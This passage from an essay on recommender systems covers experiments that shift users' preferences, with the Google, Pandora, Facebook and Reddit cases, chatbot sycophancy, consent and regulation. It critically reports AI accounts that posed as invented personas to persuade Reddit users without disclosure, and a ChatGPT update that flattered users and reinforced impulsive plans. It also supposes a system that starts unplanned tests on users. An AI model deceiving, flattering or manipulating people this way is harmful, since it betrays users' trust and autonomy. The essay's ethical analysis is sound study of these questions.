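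Suppose the full dose of extra horror shifts people by 0.2 and half the dose shifts them by 0.1.

| | Full dose | Half dose |
|---|---|---|
| Shift per person | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| People who get extra horror | 392 | 1,568 |
| Total shift | 78 | 157 |
| Sum of squared shifts | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Sum of cubed shifts | 3.1 | 1.6 |

Halving the dose quadruples the number of people exposed and doubles the total shift, but leaves the sum of the squared shifts unchanged. A penalty on the size of each person's shift therefore favours moving a few people far, while a penalty on its cube favours moving many people slightly. The squared penalty, which made the system cautious in earlier examples, is the same either way. A cap of 0.15 on each person's shift would rule out the full dose.

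A small dose may also stay below a threshold, like the two horror films a week in an earlier example. The company will then see no shift in preferences and may wrongly conclude that the full dose is safe.

Reducing the noise lets the company expose fewer people without raising the dose. If subscribers' tastes before the experiment have a correlation of 0.7 with their tastes afterwards, adjusting for their earlier tastes cuts the number exposed from 392 to about 200. Simulated users could help in the same way. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes a test of this. The test hides between 10% and 75% of people's answers and checks whether a language model's predictions can make up for the lost precision. The fraction saved is at most the square of the correlation between predictions and answers. A correlation of 0.3, which is about the best that Proma and colleagues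 found for people's initial ratings, would reduce the number exposed from 392 to 357 at best.

Shifts on real platforms may be smaller than 0.2. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but had no detectable effect on party allegiance. By the formula, an experiment needs about 1,090 people per group to detect a shift of 0.12. Gauthier and colleagues had about 600 people per group who started on the chronological feed, but they also adjusted for what they knew about the participants beforehand.

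If a company sizes its experiment to detect a shift of 0.2 and the true shift is 0.1, it has only a 29% chance of detecting it. The experiment also estimates the average shift, so the company learns little about who is most susceptible. It would need four times as many people, or 1,568 per group, to find out whether one half of subscribers shifts by 0.2 more than the other half.

### When to stop

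The company can expose fewer people by checking the results as they come in. If extra horror shifts people by 0.5, then 63 people per group are enough to detect it, and a company that waited for all 392 would needlessly shift another 329 people. But repeated checks produce more false alarms. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. The company might accept that rate for ending a test early, but set a stricter standard for concluding that a change is good for subscribers.

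The system can also stop experimenting once more data could no longer change its decision. Suppose it will add horror to everyone's lists only if the average shift is below 0.15. Once the plausible values all lie on one side of 0.15, more data has almost no value, so it is hard to justify exposing more people to horror to collect it.

Stopping rules work badly when shifts take time to appear. If the company adds 50 people a day to the horror group and changes in their tastes take two weeks to show, all 392 will have joined by the eighth day, before anyone has seen a result. The company would do better to start with a small group and wait at least two weeks before adding more.

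### Reversing a shift

After the experiment, the company might try to undo its effect by repeating the treatment in the opposite direction, but this can miss the starting point. In the example with two films, 20 showings of the first turn the subscriber's taste by 25 degrees. About ten showings of the second would bring it back, so 20 would take it 18 degrees past where it began. If each showing affected her less than the last, with a step of 1/(t + 1), her taste would still be 10 degrees short after 20 showings of each film. To choose the right number, the company needs to know the rule by which her taste changes, which is what the experiment was meant to find out.

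A shift may also lead people to do things that sustain it. When Gauthier and colleagues moved X users to the algorithmic feed, those users started following more conservative political activists. A chronological feed would then have shown them 60% more posts from conservative accounts than appeared in the feeds of similar users who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off would not have removed those posts, because the users had chosen to follow the accounts.

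This may be why switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on people's views. But that result comes from different users than those the study switched to the algorithmic feed. They had been on it before the study began, and the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

A film service could delete the test sessions from a subscriber's history so that its recommender stopped using them, but it couldn't erase her memory of the films or undo the friendships she had made through them. Some people will have left the service before it offers to reverse anything, and others will want to keep their new tastes.

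## Experiments on real users, consent and the law

For years, companies have measured lasting changes in their users, mostly to find out how much advertising people will tolerate. Google and the music service Pandora have each published the design and results of such experiments.

### How search users learn to ignore advertisements

People who keep seeing poor advertisements on a search page gradually stop clicking on them, while people who keep seeing good ones click more. Google's researchers call these changes ads blindness and ads sightedness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how the company measures them.

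Suppose one group of users sees the usual page (A) for three months and another sees a page with more advertisements (B). If group B clicks less, its members may have changed, or they may just be reacting to a different page. That reaction also varies with the season and with other software updates, and Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for this with a model. They therefore show both groups the same page after the three months, so any remaining difference must come from what the groups saw before. In an invented example, if group B clicked 10% less during the test and still clicks 3% less afterwards, the 3% is a change in the people. A film service could do the same by showing everyone a mixed list after a month in which only some subscribers got extra horror.

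This comparison gives no result until the treatment is over. To follow the change as it happens, the researchers add another group, which they draw afresh each day from users who otherwise get page A. On any given day, this group and the long-term B group see the same page but have different histories. In ten such tests, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level roughly along the curve

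change after time t = L(1 − e^(−kt))

where L is the eventual change and k is the speed of learning, which was about the same in all ten. If half the change came in the first month, a two-week test would show less than 30% of it and a three-month test about 88%.

Users in these studies typically saw altered advertising for about three months. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, trace the changes in clicking to the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked before. After these studies, the company changed its service for everyone. In 2011 it revised the auction that decides which advertisements appear, giving more weight to how satisfied people are after clicking. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search page by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

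All of these measurements are averages over large groups, so they are less useful for an influence penalty, but the company also can't use them to pick out susceptible people.

### Twenty-one months of advertisements on Pandora

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million Pandora listeners between June 2014 and April 2016. A control group of 18 million kept the usual advertising schedule. Nine other groups, each of about 1.8 million, had three, four or six breaks an hour, with one, two or an average of 1.5 advertisements per break. Each listener stayed in the same group throughout. In practice, the group with the fewest advertisements heard 2.7 an hour, the control group 3.6 and the group with the most 5.0.

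In the final month, the heaviest group listened for 2.9% fewer hours than the control group, and the lightest group for 1.8% more. Most of the change came from people listening on fewer days or leaving altogether, and much less came from people listening for less time on the days they tuned in. The effect kept growing for 12 to 15 months. Goli and colleagues estimate that a test of a month or two could have understated the effect by a factor of three.

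About 5.4 million listeners were in the three groups that got clearly more advertisements than usual. Someone who was in the group with the most advertisements from the start and listened for an hour a day would have heard roughly 900 extra advertisements. The researchers' regressions imply that, because of the extra advertisements, about 8,500 people in that group had stopped listening by the end and about 3,650 were paying for the version without advertisements.

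The study also shows how badly existing records can mislead. Goli and colleagues tried to estimate the same effect from the control group alone, as a company that had not run an experiment would have to.

| Method | Estimated change in listening hours for each extra advertisement per hour |
|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% |
| Comparing listeners who happened to hear more or fewer | −3.5% |
| The same, adjusting for age, postcode and earlier listening | −6.3% |
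| Using differences in advertisers' demand across regions and age groups | −11.5% |

The last method relies on a kind of natural experiment, and its estimate is more than five times too large. Part of the problem is that advertisers limit how often one person hears the same advertisement. People who listen all day reach those limits and then hear fewer advertisements, so advertisements appear to drive people away when in fact heavy listening reduces the advertisements. For paid subscriptions, the estimate from the records even had the wrong sign. A designer who wants to avoid experimenting on people should therefore be wary of a penalty fitted to records, even after careful adjustment.

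Neither company measured people's preferences separately from their behaviour. Pandora's listeners may have taken months to notice the extra advertisements, or they may have lost the habit of listening. Their taste in music could have stayed the same in either case. Pandora also didn't give every group the same advertising schedule after the experiment, so the results don't show whether listeners would have come back.

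The public does not know what Pandora changed as a result, because the researchers agreed with the company not to discuss policy implications. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later experiment there that varied advertising for more than seven million people over 18 months to look for differences between them. According to Goli and colleagues, the experiment showed that moving advertisements from some users to others could raise subscription profits without lowering overall advertising profits, though listeners might be worse off. Google's tests led to fewer advertisements for everyone on mobile search, but knowing who responds to what can also help a company pressure the people most likely to pay.

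### Facebook's altered feeds

Most product tests attract no attention. Collis notes in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands a day. They also keep one group of users out of every test to measure the tests' combined long-run effect. Such a group could serve as a baseline drawn from real people, although its members would still use the platform's ordinary recommender.

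In a Facebook experiment that became notorious in 2014, researchers from the company and Cornell University reduced the number of positive posts in some people's News Feeds and of negative posts in others' for a week. The study involved 689,003 users, according to *Informed consent in social media research* (Chiong, 2014). People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive and more negative words themselves, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations. The study measured the words people used during that week, so it provides no evidence of lasting change.

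According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the outcry arose mainly because users had consented to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms of service and because nobody outside the project had given the study a meaningful ethical review. PNAS, which published the study, added an expression of concern that mentioned questions about informed consent and the chance to opt out. Swissinfo reports that Facebook defended the experiment as important for testing the emotional impact of its feed but later admitted to handling it the wrong way.

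Ethicists disagreed about the study. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* cites Michelle Meyer among those who found it acceptable and wanted more studies like it, and Recuber among those who opposed it. The paper itself holds that the participants were manipulated and harmed. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* argues that people objected more to the unequal relationship between researchers and users than to the effects of the research.

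The argument for the study starts from the fact that Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, without knowing how this affected their moods. If the company may lawfully and decently show everyone feed A or show everyone feed B, it seems odd to forbid it from showing each to half of its users to find out which is better. This is a good argument for comparing two versions that the company might reasonably have adopted anyway, but a weaker one for testing a feed stripped of cheerful posts, which few companies would adopt except as an experiment.

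This defense is weaker still for a probe. A company can't say that both treatments seemed acceptable when its system expected the probe itself to do more harm than good by the designer's own measure.

### An undisclosed test of persuasion on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested how well language models could persuade people on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users mark replies that change their minds. Neither the users nor the moderators knew about the experiment. According to the researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they randomly assigned each selected post to one of three methods. The first gave the models only the post. The second added the poster's sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third used a model trained on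 replies that had previously succeeded on the forum. In each case the software wrote 16 replies, another model picked the best through a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted it, usually after about 15 minutes.

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. After leaving out posts that were later deleted, the researchers analysed 478.

| Method | Replies that the author marked as changing her view |
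|---|---|
| The post alone | 17% |
| The post and a profile of its author | 18% |
| Trained on successful replies | 9% |
| Human replies, for comparison | 3% |

The researchers controlled for the advantage of replying early, but they left out more than half of the posts. This could distort the comparison if people who had changed their minds were more or less likely to delete theirs. A mark also records what someone thought that day, and the summary reports no later check on whether the change lasted. Profiling people made no detectable difference, since the uncertainty ranges for the first two methods are almost the same (12% to 23% and 13% to 25%).

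The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts' personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said that telling people would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every reply for harm. They added that people come to the forum to ask for arguments against their own views. The university considered the risks minimal and the findings valuable.

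Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to other people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), compared taking part in a study to providing a service, which means that researchers have to tell participants about the risks even when these are low.

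The objections seem stronger here. Someone who posts an opinion on ChangeMyView has asked for arguments, but she hasn't agreed to be told invented life stories or to have a stranger compile a profile of her. Checking the replies by hand didn't help, because the false identities passed. Gilbert's point also applies to people the software never replied to. An influence penalty that adds up the changes in individual users' preferences would miss the damage to a community in which nobody knows who is real.

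The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project, which it received in April 2024 as one of four studies, and called it "exceptionally challenging", according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Swissinfo adds that the committee recommended informing participants as far as possible and following the platform's rules. The university told 404 Media that this advice was not binding (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the committee said it would review such work more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

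A less intrusive method could have addressed part of the question. Retraction Watch notes that OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of ChangeMyView's discussions, without posting anything to the forum. Such a test can compare a model's arguments with people's, but someone or something still has to judge whether the original poster would have been persuaded, and language models judged this poorly in Chen and colleagues' study.

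### Product tests of a chatbot

An ordinary product test can favour chatbot behaviour that influences people, even when nobody is studying influence. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had become sycophantic. It flattered people and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The following month, the company said that users in a small test had seemed to like the new version, but some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The training had included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

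Flattery tends to raise approval immediately, so a test that measured approval was bound to miss the problem. OpenAI would have needed something like Google's design, with a period afterwards in which both groups used the same model, to find out whether weeks of agreement from the chatbot made people more certain of their opinions or more dependent on it. That test would have exposed more people to a harmful version for longer. OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a release, and that it planned to let users opt in to some early tests.

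### What the rules cover

In the United States, the main protection for people in experiments is the Common Rule, a set of federal regulations that normally requires informed consent and independent review. It applies to research that a federal agency runs or funds, although some universities apply it more widely. It generally does not cover a private company that tests its own users with its own money. Cornell's review board decided that the Facebook study was also outside its programme because it was "conducted by Facebook, Inc. for internal purposes", as quoted in *Researching Mental Health Disorders in the Era of Social Media*. *Protecting human research participants in the age of big data*, an editorial by Fiske and Hauser (2014), noted that the episode had drawn attention to the differences between commercial and academic research.

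The Common Rule has a second limit, which matters more for a system that runs its own tests. The rule covers only research, which it defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A recommender that gives the subscriber a tailored session uses the result to choose what to show her next week. So even a publicly funded service could argue that this is personalisation and needs no review.

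Members of Congress have tried to fill part of the gap with the DETOUR Act, a bill first introduced in 2019. It would stop the largest online services from dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without their informed consent, and would require an independent review board. The version introduced in 2023 lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The bill's wording fits an experiment that employees plan, with a treatment group and a control group. A system that tests every new subscriber creates no such groups, and its owner could deny intending an experiment.

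The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer in one respect. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the technique's aim or only its effect, and according to the Act's preamble, nobody need have intended the harm. A system could therefore break the rule by starting an experiment that no employee planned. But the other conditions are hard to meet. Recommending a horror film openly is not deceptive, and a new taste for horror is hardly significant harm. A chatbot that posed as an abuse survivor to see whether this changed people's minds would be a more plausible violation.

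The Act also generally requires informed consent for testing certain high-risk systems on people in real-world conditions before they go on the market. As adopted, its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit and systems intended to influence how people vote, but not film recommendation. Even for systems on the list, the testing rules cover a planned, temporary test before release, whereas the system in the running example learns from its users for as long as it operates.

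Two conditions in these testing rules would cause problems if a legislator extended them to changes in preferences. A test may last up to six months, with one six-month extension, but the effects at Pandora kept growing for 12 to 15 months. The system's recommendations must also be reversible, but a change in preferences may not be.

None of these rules clearly covers a film service whose system chooses to test its subscribers, because they depend on who pays for the work, whether someone planned an experiment or how serious the harm is. A rule for this case could instead depend on whether a system gave someone a treatment it rated as worse for them in order to learn from their reaction. The comparison with a frozen copy, described earlier, would provide the evidence.

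### Consenting to an effect that nobody knows

Even a company that wanted to ask a subscriber's permission would have trouble doing so, since she can consent to something only if she knows what it is. The system tests her because it doesn't know how she will react, so neither she nor the company can say what she would be agreeing to.

The argument would rule out every medical trial if put so strongly. Patients agree to a range of possible outcomes, and the Common Rule provides for telling them, where appropriate, that a treatment may carry risks nobody can yet foresee. In the running example, the service could tell the subscriber that half of people like her would gain 11 from its testing policy and half would lose 3, and she could make a sensible decision on that basis.

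The range has to be right, though. If the shift in her preferences shows too late, as in the earlier example of a delayed reaction, she could lose 33. If the service had described the risk using its own posterior, she would have consented to a loss of only 3. Consent based on a model of preference change is unreliable if the model is wrong. It would be safer to describe the worst outcome under any plausible model, which is also the basis for a hard cap on influence.

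A change in preferences also alters the person who judges the outcome. Suppose the service asks the subscriber afterwards whether she minds having come to like horror. If the test worked on her, she probably doesn't mind. The people the test influenced most may approve of it most, and their approval is partly a result of the test.

Staged consent is meant to limit how much unforeseen change a subscriber agrees to at once. The service gets permission for a few sessions, tells her how they seem to have affected her and asks again before going on. But the first stage may already have changed the preferences behind her second answer, so it would help if she set a limit at the start, such as stopping if horror ever makes up more than a quarter of what she chooses. The stages also have to be long enough for effects to appear. If Pandora had asked a listener after one month, the listener would have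 been deciding based on about a third of the eventual effect.

Asking for consent also changes who takes part. Suppose half of subscribers are easily moved, and 40% of the steady ones agree to a test but only 10% of the easily moved ones do, perhaps because they know they are easily moved. Then only 20% of participants are easily moved. That is below the 25% at which tailoring stops being worthwhile, so a service that applied the result to everyone would start tailoring. But 60% of those who refused are easily moved, so each tailored session would be worth −1.4 on average for this group, leaving them worse off because of a test they had declined. A service that asks for consent should therefore leave those who refuse on plain sessions, whatever it learns from the others.

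Sometimes full disclosure would spoil the result, as the Zurich researchers said of their study. A person can still agree in advance to a test and learn the details later. For example, the service could ask permission to vary her recommendations within stated limits for the next three months, then explain exactly what it did. It could also describe the whole test to a separate group of subscribers, who would not need to undergo it, and ask whether they would have agreed to take part. If most of them said no, the company would have a good reason not to run the test.

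Researchers who don't ask for consent often rely on debriefing. The Common Rule allows a review board to waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the research couldn't practicably be done otherwise, and it calls for telling people afterwards where appropriate. The Zurich researchers also planned to inform the forum after their experiment. Debriefing lets people object and perhaps withdraw their data, but it comes too late to protect them from the influence. It may also miss people who have left, and a notice on the forum might not have reached those who wrote the hundreds of deleted posts.

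If a system starts an experiment itself, the company can debrief users only if it knows the experiment happened. A frozen copy of the system could also help here. The service could log each session in which the system recommended different films from the copy, and tell the subscriber that it had shown her those films partly to see how she would react.

Independent review can cover some of what consent omits, including harm to people who aren't participants. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media experiments* argues for involving participants in such decisions, and the moderators of ChangeMyView told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. But a review board normally approves a written plan, and a system that chooses its tests as it goes along doesn't have one. The board would instead have to approve limits,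 such as which recommendations the system may vary, how far it may shift any one person and how long the company must follow people up. These limits would also have to be built into the software so that the system can't run a test outside them. The Zurich committee could only give advice, and the researchers went ahead without following it.
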